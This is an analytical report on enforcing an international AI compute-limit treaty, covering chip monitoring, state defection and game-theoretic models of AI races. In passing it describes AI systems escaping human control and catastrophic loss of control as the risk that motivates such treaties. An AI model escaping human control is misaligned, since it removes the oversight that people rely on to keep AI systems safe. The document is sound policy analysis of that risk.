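# Sovereignty, Defection and the Enforcement of an International AI Compute Agreement

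## The proposed agreement and the argument that it cannot be enforced

A compute agreement is a proposed form of arms control for artificial intelligence (AI). Member states would limit the computing power, or "compute", that anyone under their authority may use to train an advanced AI system, or would at least report training above a set size. Supporters fear that far more capable systems could escape human control, help terrorists obtain new biological weapons, or upset the balance between nuclear powers. No such agreement is in force. The dialogue on "super intelligence" that the United States and China announced in September 2026 has no verification or enforcement mechanism, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). A later understanding between the two presidents concerns human involvement in military decisions and does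 not cover training. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement that included it.

A common objection to a limit on compute is that nobody could enforce it, even if it were a good idea, because states have no government above them and each would gain by signing, claiming to comply and training AI in secret. Judging this objection requires knowing what the limit would apply to and what states would have to do.

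### Why the proposals aim at compute

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. In training, a computer adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model performs well on a mass of data. One complete training computation is called a training run, and engineers measure its size by counting arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations). DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or three trillion trillion. Running a finished model to answer questions, called inference, also takes compute, but a limit on training still allows it.

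In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, an example treaty with a commentary on each article. MIRI is a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence (AI that surpasses people at every cognitive task). The treaty uses compute as a proxy for what a model can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit a model's abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict these before training, whereas developers can estimate the FLOP in advance.

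Compute is also easier to police than knowledge because it is physical. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only builder of the lithography machines needed to make those processors. A state could not easily copy this supply chain in secret. The largest data centres that house the chips are recognisable by their buildings and power draw. Stocks of chips are usually measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure about a site of 1,000.

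Algorithms have no such footprint, and their improvement makes compute a weak proxy for ability. Scher and colleagues adopt an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that pace, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 9 × 10^24 today. A fixed limit on compute therefore permits more capable models over time unless states keep lowering it or restrict research that makes training more efficient, and the MIRI draft provides for both.

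### What the MIRI draft would require

The United States and China form the core of the draft. They are the first two members of an Executive Council, which takes its decisions by consensus, and each can veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement from day to day. Other states may join, and those that stay out lose access to AI chips. The central rules concern the size of training runs:

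| Training run | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report and no approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | A report in advance, with code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site; only training methods on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | A ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles or medicine |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | A ban |

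Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses that need further study. The draft is also inconsistent about the middle band, because the article requires approval while the commentary describes reporting without approval. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Under the ban, the owners could keep running these models but could not train successors of the same size.

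A rule on training runs would achieve little if anyone could hide a large stock of chips, so the draft governs the chips as well. Within 120 days each state must locate every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents on its territory and bring it into a declared facility that inspectors can enter. The threshold of 16 is based on how long a cluster of that size would take to reach the draft's limits on training. One H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, so sixteen perform about 1.6 × 10^16. The chips run twice as fast at 8-bit precision, but Scher and colleagues assume that only half of that capacity does useful work, so the effective rate is the same. At this rate an unmonitored cluster of sixteen chips would reach 10^22 FLOP, where the middle band begins, in 7.3 days, and 10^24 FLOP, where the ban begins, in two years.

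The same arithmetic shows that the training limit depends heavily on the cluster limit. About 390 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in thirty days. They would cost some $12 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give (roughly $500,000 for sixteen), which is a trivial sum for a state.

The agreement puts declared chips under continuous monitoring. States update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips, and inspectors follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Monitoring there includes cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared computations to check whether the results match. If the technical body cannot tell what a set of chips is doing, the operator must switch them off.

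The draft relies on three ways to detect undeclared chips. These are national technical means (satellites and other ways of watching a state without its cooperation), whistleblowers, who are promised asylum, and challenge inspections of suspect sites, with access within 24 hours. However, a challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, and the inspected state must accept the members of the team. As long as the Council consists of the United States and China, either can lawfully block a challenge inspection on its own soil. The other state is then left with a list of countermeasures that starts with diplomacy and sanctions and extends to disrupting the violator's AI development.

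Scher and colleagues say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. The enforcement objection is that the limit would not hold even if countries signed the agreement.

### The objection in four premises

Stated in full, the argument runs:

1. No authority stands above states that could compel them to keep the agreement.
2. Each state gains by defecting, that is, by breaking the limit while the others keep it.
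3. A state can hide its violation, for instance in a secret national laboratory with undeclared chips, or can refuse to admit inspectors.
4. No response comes that is strong enough, or early enough, to make defection unprofitable.

Therefore each state will claim compliance and violate.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, and the vetoes in the MIRI draft amount to an admission of it. On its own it proves little, since people and states keep many agreements that nobody can force them to keep because they would lose more than they gained by breaking them. The second premise supplies the motive for breaking the agreement, but the gain it describes can only be the gain before the other parties react. The fourth premise concerns whether any gain is left afterwards.

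The third premise groups hiding a laboratory with turning inspectors away, but the two acts have very different effects. If the laboratory is well hidden, the other parties don't know about the violation and so won't respond, which makes the fourth premise true. The other parties do know when a state turns inspectors away, and they can react. That state can still claim to be complying, but it has lost the benefit of secrecy, and its gain now depends wholly on how the others respond.

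### Who argues this

David Sacks, the technology investor who served as President Trump's AI "czar" and still advises him, gave the shortest version of this argument. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that he told Fox News in September 2026, "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify." He said that China had already rejected a slower pace of development and that, unlike in the Cold War with the Soviet Union, it would be impossible to check whether China honoured a commitment on AI.

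Fifteen months earlier, Sacks had sounded more confident about verification. *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled* (Alper, 2025) reports him pointing out that AI chips sit in server racks eight feet tall that weigh two tons, and saying it was "very easy to basically verify that they're where they're supposed to be". He was answering the worry that buyers abroad would pass American chips on to China. In such a case, the seller knows how many racks it shipped and where they went, and can make access a condition of the sale. Under a compute agreement, inspectors would also have to look for undeclared racks in a country with its own chip makers, and find out what the declared racks were computing. The two statements are therefore compatible, but the earlier one counts against reading the later one too broadly, because verification in the MIRI draft starts with locating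 large racks, which Sacks called easy. In May 2026, he also supported opening a dialogue with Beijing, though he expected limited results, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*.

Kelly and Feng (2026), in *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?*, summarised the view of Trump and his advisers that if the United States restrains itself, China might make a promise, break it and use the time to pull ahead. The harm would be the head start that the violator gains while the other side keeps its word.

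Michaela Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies, went furthest. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) assert that Beijing favours AI arms control because it "intends to cheat", an argument that the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) also issued in July 2026. They argue that the rule of law would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. They see the same pattern in Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and in Soviet conduct under the nuclear agreements of the Cold War. They also cite the strategist Colin Gray, whose *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992) they paraphrase as holding that meaningful constraints between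 strategic and cultural adversaries are politically impossible. So paraphrased, Gray's thesis concerns political aims more than technique, and better sensors would not answer it. It is also a universal claim, so a single agreement that meaningfully constrained two such adversaries would refute it.

Dodge and Hochberg make two arguments about verification. The first is that the same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with no visible change for an inspector to find. This is a serious problem for rules on how states *use* AI, but much less so for limits on the size of a training run or the number of chips in one building. The second argument applies directly to the compute agreement. It holds that computing time, model weights (the parameters of a finished model), talent and electricity cannot be inspected or capped. Their main evidence is the evasion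 of American export controls. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misstating the destination of servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips.

Yet they propose a stricter version of the same controls, which would cover even "the chips already in the wild". Denying chips to a rival is easier than inspecting its data centres, so this position does not contradict itself. But a government that could track chips closely enough to keep them out of China would also know a good deal about how many China had bought, though less about the chips China makes for itself.

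McBride and Thierer (2025) made an earlier, broader form of the claim in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, which concerns safety agreements in general rather than limits on compute. They argue that when security or prosperity is at stake, nations "cheat and fail to live up to their legal commitments". They accept that states could monitor nuclear and similar treaties effectively, because the components were scarce, expensive or hard to move. Frontier AI chips currently fit that description fairly well, but McBride and Thierer respond that the cost of training is changing fast and that monitors would need access to models, data and code that rivals would never grant. Their case against a compute agreement therefore depends partly on a forecast about hardware and partly on the assumption that inspectors must examine the models themselves.

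There is distrust on the Chinese side too. Before the September summit, an account linked to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks could begin only once the United States had shown that safety rules were equally effective for its own companies, according to the Associated Press. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips.

### Three meanings of "unenforceable"

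People who call a compute agreement unenforceable may mean that nobody can compel a state to comply, that nobody can detect a violation, or that no response would leave a state worse off for violating the agreement. Critics switch between these meanings, and their evidence does not always support the one they intend.

According to Dodge and Hochberg, the other powers knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to act. The episode is therefore not evidence that states can hide what they do. Sacks's complaint in September 2026 was about detection, and firmer resolve in Washington would not address it, because a government cannot punish a secret laboratory it cannot find.

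The absence of a world government is a weaker ground than either. It rules out only the kind of remedy that courts and police supply inside a state. The other parties may still be able to penalize a violator themselves, for example by resuming the training they had given up or by cutting off the violator's supply of chips. If such measures are strong and early enough, the agreement can hold with no authority above the states to compel them; otherwise it fails because of the fourth premise.

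### Every state, or some state

The conclusion set out above, that each state will claim compliance and violate the agreement, is much stronger than the claim that some state might cheat. It requires the second, third and fourth premises to hold for every party, including states that have few chips and no prospect of a lead, and states where a journalist or a disgruntled engineer could expose a secret programme. Few of the critics believe this. Dodge and Hochberg say outright that American institutions ruled out cheating under past treaties. They argue that the United States should stay out because China would violate the agreement and the United States would not.

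A more modest conclusion, that relying on the agreement would be unsafe, requires only that some state might violate it and have the means to profit. This version is harder to rebut, since no treaty can rule out a breach, but it does not settle whether to sign. That would depend on how likely a violation is and how far the violator would get before the others noticed and acted, weighed against the dangers of having no limit at all.

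How much cheating an agreement can survive also depends on its purpose. One meant to slow a race and give early warning could survive a modest breach. MIRI's aim leaves far less room, since according to the commentary on the draft, a breakout to superintelligence "by anyone, anywhere, cannot be allowed to happen even once". But exceeding the compute limit is not enough to produce a superintelligence. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with three times the proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP and is not one. A violator would have to go well beyond the limit, or find much better algorithms, and finish before the other parties could stop it.

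## When breaking an agreement pays

Whether a state gains by breaking a compute limit depends on how far it gets before the other parties react and how they react. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, uses both factors to give exact conditions under which the state gains. These conditions hold for any agreement that no higher authority can enforce, including fishing quotas and missile limits.

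### A single round

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) reports that most writers credit it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who studied it at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The name comes from a story in which a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each of them freedom for testifying against the other. For present purposes the players are two states that have promised to observe a limit. Each decides whether to comply or defect without seeing what the other does. Four payoffs are possible for each state:

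- T (the "temptation"), if it defects while the other complies
- R (the "reward"), if both comply
- P (the "punishment"), if both defect
- S (the "sucker's payoff"), if it complies while the other defects

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. The table uses T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, with state A's payoff first.

| | B complies | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
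| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B complies, A gets 3 by complying and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by complying and 1 by defecting. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same holds for B. So both defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had complied.

This conclusion is hard to avoid because A does not have to predict what B will do and only needs to know how it ranks its own four payoffs. Trust does not help either, since a state that was certain the other would comply would still defect.

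The payoffs must include everything the government cares about, such as the cost of the secret programme, the risk of a scandal at home and the danger of the technology itself. A government that gives these enough weight may rank mutual compliance (R) above cheating while the others comply (T). It is then not in a prisoner's dilemma, even if a general looking only at military advantage would think it was.

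### Repetition and the weight of the future

Under a treaty, states choose repeatedly, and each can react to what the others did before. The mathematician John Nash recognized early that this matters, when he commented on an experiment in which Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row. He described a strategy now called grim trigger, in which a player complies until the other side defects and then defects in every later round.

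Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state places on the next period compared with the present one. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year counts as 9 today. Impatience lowers δ. A belief that the agreement will soon collapse for an unrelated reason also lowers it, because a fixed chance of collapse each period has the same effect as discounting.

Suppose both states use grim trigger. A state that always complies receives R in every period:

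R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

A state that defects receives T once and P from then on:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

Complying is at least as good when R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives the condition

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The numerator is the one-off gain from defecting. The denominator is that gain plus the loss, R − P, that the state suffers in each later period. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the condition is δ ≥ 2/4, or 0.5. A state with δ = 0.9 values permanent compliance at 30 and defection at 14, so it complies out of self-interest.

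An agreement that meets this condition for every party is self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it given how the others would respond to a breach. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) gives the example of the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Either superpower could easily tell whether the other had resumed atmospheric testing, and could then resume its own.

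Compliance can last in this model, but mutual defection is also stable, because a state that expects the other to defect in every round gains nothing by complying alone. Under grim trigger, a single false alarm ends the agreement for good. Under a milder rule such as tit for tat, in which each side copies the other's last move, the parties can recover from a single breach, but the threatened penalty is smaller.

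A known end date causes a different problem. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both states defect then. Since they will defect in the last round whatever happens, neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fearon thinks this matters little in practice, because cooperation need not unravel if the parties do not all know the same end date. Flood and Dresher's colleagues did not defect in every round, even though they knew they would play exactly a hundred.

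### Delay in detection

So far the other state has noticed the defection after one period. Suppose instead that it needs k periods to detect the violation and respond. The violator then receives T for k periods and P afterwards, and complying is at least as good when

R ≥ (1 − δ^k) T + δ^k P

This rearranges to

δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The right-hand side is the same as before, but δᵏ must now be at least that large. With the payoffs above, δ must be at least 0.84 (the fourth root of 0.5) when k = 4, and at least 0.94 when k = 12.

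The condition is surprisingly lenient about slow detection. A government with δ = 0.9 per year would comply even if the others needed six years to catch it, but would cheat if they needed seven. This is because the gain from cheating in the model is an income that stops once the others respond, so nothing the violator built in the meantime gives it a lasting advantage.

In his version of the model, Fearon makes the same point using the detection lag, the time the other side needs to detect a defection and respond. If the lag were zero, he notes, a state would gain nothing by reneging and there would be no enforcement problem. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which is about building compliance checks into AI chips, uses this reasoning against the objection that the incentive to defect from an AI agreement would be too great. Such checks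 would let the other parties abandon their own restraint as soon as one defected, so the defector could hardly build a large lead. It could still gain by defecting if it could do something decisive very quickly, perhaps within hours.

### When one undetected success ends the game

Every condition above relies on punishment after the fact. The violator gains until the others find out, and then its payoff drops to P. But if the violation succeeds so completely that the others can no longer punish it, the violator's payoff never drops.

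For a state with δ = 0.9 that could cheat for four years before anyone responded, complying is worth 30. Cheating is worth 23.8 if it brings 5 a year for those four years and 1 a year afterward, so the state complies. But if four undetected years would bring permanent supremacy worth 10 a year, cheating is worth 82.8. No value of δ below 1 would then make the state comply, because a violator does better than a complier both during the four years and after them. Patience increases the incentive to cheat in this case, since a state that cares more about the future places more value on a permanent prize.

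Fearon makes a related point about civil wars. A faction that takes control of the state may be able to eliminate its opponents or permanently weaken them, so the threat of retaliation does little to secure a power-sharing agreement. Whether a lead in AI could be similarly permanent is an empirical question that the mathematics does not settle. If it could, the threat of later retaliation would not be enough, and the agreement would depend on catching the violator before it secured that lead.

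### The required chance of detection

Let complying be worth zero. A state that cheats gains G if it succeeds and loses L if the others catch it in time, which here means early enough for their response to take the gain away and impose a loss as well. If q is the chance of timely detection, cheating is worth (1 − q)G − qL on average. This is below zero, and cheating does not pay, when

q > G / (G + L)

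Timely detection has to be more than 25 percent likely when G = 10 and L = 30, and more than 91 percent likely when G = 100 and L = 10. The same inspectors could therefore be good enough for one agreement but not for another.

The gain from successful cheating, G, is T − R, and the loss on detection, L, is R − P. G / (G + L) therefore equals (T − R) / (T − P), the same fraction as in the repeated game. Cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection in the one-off gamble, or the weight on the future in the repeated game, is at least this large.

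If L is zero, the required chance is 100 percent. A response that only returns the violator to where it started does not deter, because the violator loses nothing by trying. The others must also be willing to act on what they find. If they have a 40 percent chance of detecting a violation in time but respond to only half of those they detect, the effective chance is 20 percent, which is too low even for G = 10 and L = 30. According to Dodge and Hochberg, the Treaty of Versailles failed in this way.

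*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies this logic to a pause in frontier AI development between a leading and a following country. A secret advance is final unless the other country detects it in time, in which case both return to racing. In this report's notation, Gan sets T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1.0 and S = 0.6 for both countries. Cheating then gains a country 0.7 if undetected and loses it 1.5 if detected, so about a 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough to deter it.

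The 32 percent is enough to deter cheating only if the government calculates as the model assumes. A government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. To keep the success rate of actual attempts below 10 percent, the other parties would need about six times as much monitoring, according to Gan's formula.

Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement, which is R − P = 1.5 in Gan's example. This limit produces the clock in the title because chip stocks keep growing during the pause, so a secret project that starts later catches up faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader if it started at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it started two years in. A shorter catch-up time requires more intensive monitoring. After 18.9 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to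 either side, and cooperation ends even though nobody has cheated.

The date depends on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, and doubling the assumed cost of monitoring rules out the agreement from the start. The mechanism needs only growing chip stocks, so an agreement that froze them would keep that date from getting closer. Gan also finds that a follower that overtook the paused leader would not stay ahead to the end in this simulation, so the game describes a case where even a temporary lead is worth having.

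### Whether the threat is believable

Deterrence fails if the violator expects the others to back down. In the prisoner's dilemma they will not, because a state does better by racing when the other side races (P) than by holding back alone (S). It would therefore want to carry out its threat to resume the race.

The leader's threat to resume racing is not credible if the race is dangerous enough. In Gan's illustrative payoffs, racing by both countries carries a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, and resuming is still worthwhile for the leader. Gan then substitutes the higher risks of a published scenario, in which a race begun at the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breach by resuming the race. The follower can foresee this, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower from breaching. The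 threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research during the pause, when the risk has fallen far enough.

Supporters of a compute agreement often say both that a race would be catastrophic and that the threat of a renewed race would keep states honest. The second claim becomes weaker as the first becomes more convincing. Supporters would therefore need penalties other than racing, such as the sanctions in the MIRI draft.

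### The stag hunt

The danger of the race can also make winning alone less attractive than joint restraint. T then falls below R, and the game becomes a stag hunt. The name comes from a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each would rather share the stag, but a hunter who waits for it while the other chases a hare gets nothing.

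In a stag hunt a state has no reason to cheat on a partner that complies. It cheats only from fear that the partner will. Let R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, and let p be the chance that the other state complies. Complying is then worth 4p on average, and defecting is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Complying is better when

4p > 2 + p, that is, when p > 2/3

The state keeps the agreement if it thinks the other's compliance more than two-thirds likely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* uses payoffs of 2 for a shared stag, 1 for a hare and 0 for the hunter left alone, which put the turning point at one half. In general, compliance pays when

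p > (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)]

Mutual compliance and mutual defection are both stable here, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do. Trust therefore determines the outcome, though it made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma. Verification reassures each government that the other is complying, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma its purpose was to deter a government that wanted to cheat.

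States can also make compliance safer by reducing the harm to a state that complies alone, for instance by ensuring that it could catch up quickly. If S rises from 0 to 1 in the example, the required confidence falls from two-thirds to one-half.

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence has this structure, which they call a trust dilemma, because the race is so dangerous to everyone in it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead models the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a state's security as the state's own AI capability minus a positive number ψ (psi) times its rival's. A state that pauses alone always loses on this measure, but the measure produces a prisoner's dilemma by itself only if ψ exceeds 1. If ψ is less than 1, both states score higher when both race than when both hold back, so neither has a reason on this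 measure to want an agreement. The dilemma then comes entirely from the risk of losing control of the AI, which the measure leaves out.

### Bargaining comes before enforcement

All these models start with an agreement already in place. Fearon argues that this leaves out half of the problem. Before the parties can enforce a treaty, they have to bargain over its terms, because there are almost always many ways to write it and they disagree about which is best.

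His model has two phases. In the first, two states choose between two possible deals. Each holds out for the one it prefers, and bears the cost of having no agreement, until one of them gives way. In the second they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen deal, with the detection lag described above. A deal survives if

e^(−rΔ) ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

for each state, where r is the rate at which the state discounts the future and Δ is the detection lag. This is the condition on δ^k in continuous time.

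R now depends on how the deal divides the benefit, so lopsided deals are harder to enforce. Suppose that each year cooperation yields a benefit of 1 for the two states to divide, cheating alone yields 2 for the cheater, and each state loses 1 if both defect. At a discount rate of 10 percent, an equal split is enforceable with a detection lag of up to 6.9 years. An 80 to 20 split is enforceable only with a lag of up to 5.1 years, because the state with the smaller share has less to lose. A rule that preserved one country's lead would make a compute agreement harder to enforce for the same reason.

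Fearon's main result is that patience makes an agreement easier to enforce but can delay reaching it. Earlier theorists had held that states cooperate more easily when they care more about the future, or have a longer "shadow of the future". But a state that expects to live with a deal for decades also has more reason to hold out for a better one, and it loses relatively little by waiting another year. In one of Fearon's examples, each state loses five times as much per year without an agreement as the difference between the two possible deals is worth. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the expected wait is one year, and the states have a 63 percent chance of agreeing within that year. If they are more patient, with a discount rate of 5 percent, the expected wait doubles and the chance of agreeing within a year falls to 39 percent.

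These figures describe the slowest outcome the model allows, and they depend on there being only two possible deals. If states can propose any compromise and know what each deal is worth to the other, the usual models predict immediate agreement. Fearon admits that bargaining theory does not settle what happens when states are unsure what a deal is worth to the other side, as real governments are. He offers the early Cold War as an illustration. In 1955 the American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, argued that the United States should not give up its military advantage for little in return, because the Soviet economy could not keep up indefinitely. Monitoring was difficult, but on Fearon's reading the United States refused to settle mainly because it expected better terms later.

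An AI agreement could fail in the same way. Two patient governments might be able to enforce a limit and still spend years arguing over where to set it, while training continued. The enforcement objection does not cover this failure, and better inspection would do little to prevent it.

### From an incentive to a prediction

The enforcement objection is that states will cheat because they have an incentive to. This does not follow if the incentive is only that T is greater than R, because a state with δ = 0.9 in the first example has that incentive and still complies. If cheating pays even after the others have responded, a state that acts on its interests will cheat. But anyone who argues this has to show that, under the particular agreement, detection is too slow or too unlikely, or the penalty too small.

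Fearon reports other researchers' finding that states generally comply well with their agreements, and he cites the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who held that theorists greatly exaggerate the fear of deliberate cheating. But he explains that this is weaker evidence against the prediction than it seems, because governments seldom bargain seriously over agreements they expect to be unenforceable, and they promise only as much as they think they can hold each other to. The treaties that exist are therefore the easier cases, and we can infer little from states' good record of keeping them about whether they would comply with a demanding limit on compute.

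The same selection effect weakens the critics' prediction of mass violation. If every government expected every other to cheat, they would probably sign a vague agreement or none at all, rather than a strict treaty that they all secretly break. Mass violation would require governments to badly misjudge each other when they sign.

A sceptic can reply that such mistakes are likely, because states do not know which game they are in. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily the game changes in a model where two states choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Four situations can arise, depending on the gap between the states, the advantage of winning, the uncertainty about the technology and the perceived harm of losing control of it: each state wants to pause whatever the other does, both race, they face a stag hunt, or the leader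 pauses while the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it. Each government acts on its own perception of that harm, which a rival cannot observe directly.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives a smaller example. In each round of its race game, two players get a higher payoff if both choose unsafe development (2) than if both choose safe development (1). Game theorists call this ordering deadlock, and players in a deadlock have no use for an agreement. Over the whole race, however, two consistently safe players earn 59 each, while two consistently unsafe players each earn an expected 68 times the chance that they avoid ruin from the risk they have built up. Mutual safety therefore earns more once that risk exceeds about 13 percent. Two governments that estimated the risk at 5 percent and 30 percent would disagree about whether an agreement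 was worth negotiating.

Doubt of this kind can destroy an agreement that both sides want. Suppose a state has the stag-hunt payoffs above and thinks there is a 40 percent chance that its rival is in a prisoner's dilemma and will cheat. It then puts the chance that the rival complies at no more than 60 percent, which is below the two-thirds threshold, so it defects. A rival with the same payoffs and suspicion also defects, so both states break the agreement even though neither wanted to exploit the other.

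Because good intentions are not enough, as the sceptic says, the parties can design the agreement for a prisoner's dilemma, the worse case, even if they do not know whether they are in one or in a stag hunt. If timely detection is likely enough to deter a state in a prisoner's dilemma, it also makes a state in a stag hunt more confident that its partner will comply. To design the agreement this way, the parties need an upper estimate of what a successful violator could gain. In the two cases worked above, an agreement that relied on a 50 percent chance of timely detection would be safe with G = 10 and L = 30, but would collapse with G = 100 and L = 10.

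## Whether states would gain by defecting on AI

How much a state could gain by breaking a compute agreement depends on the value of a lead in AI, how long the lead lasts, and the risk that the state loses control of the system it builds. Nobody has measured these quantities, and estimates of the incentive to cheat range from overwhelming to negative.

### The case for a strong incentive

The incentive to defect would be strongest if AI could give a state what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the reasoning before arguing against it. On this reasoning, artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match the best humans in every kind of mental work. The first state to control it could automate most labour, including scientific research, and turn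 the resulting economic and technological superiority into military power. If AI systems also designed their own successors, a lead of months could grow into one that rivals never closed. A government that believed this would see a secret laboratory as a chance at permanent dominance, and the threat of later punishment would not deter it.

Military and economic uses are also hard to separate. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a single cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A government therefore cannot give up the military benefits of larger training runs and keep the commercial ones, so it loses more by complying. A state that cheated would not gain the full commercial reward, however, because selling a model far better than the limit allows would expose its violation. It could still use the model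 in its armed forces, intelligence services and research institutes.

A leader may give up more than a follower by agreeing to a freeze. If the United States would probably reach AGI first, it gives up a likely victory, while China gives up a smaller chance of winning and gains protection against losing. Roussel and colleagues find instead that the leader is more willing to pause than the laggard, but in their model two states that pause still develop superintelligence, with maximum safety, and the leader still probably wins. Which state has the stronger motive to cheat therefore depends on whether the agreement preserves the leader's advantage. If it stops progress indefinitely, the leader has the stronger motive because it loses its likely victory. If it only slows progress, the laggard does, because it would probably still lose if it complied.

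### "Racing to the Precipice"

Much of this literature builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

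A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large μ means that capability matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, where no team would do better by changing its level of safety alone. The result depends on what the teams know. If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses s = μ/(en), or complete safety once μ reaches en. If all capabilities are public, the top team chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, or complete safety once its lead reaches e. A narrow lead thus leaves little room for precautions. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

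| Setting | No capabilities known | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In this model, risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own. When capability matters a good deal and enmity is high, risk is highest if teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. But when capability matters little and enmity is low, as in the last row, teams that know each other's capabilities run less risk than teams that know only their own.

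This result raises a concern about a compute agreement, because each state can learn from a register of chips how capable its rival is. If the agreement collapsed, both would begin the race with that knowledge. But the teams in the model cannot choose to stop, and they learn only about their rivals' capabilities. Evidence that a rival has no secret laboratory, which the model leaves out, can remove the reason to race.

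Another limitation of the payoffs is that disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy, so at e = 1 a team that expects to lose gains nothing by avoiding disaster.

### Later models

Roussel and colleagues dropped that restriction. They set the value of a safe victory at 1 and let the harm from losing control, C, be any multiple of it. In their model, a state that pauses runs no risk, and a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. They took the 15 percent from surveys of researchers, which they acknowledge are uncertain.

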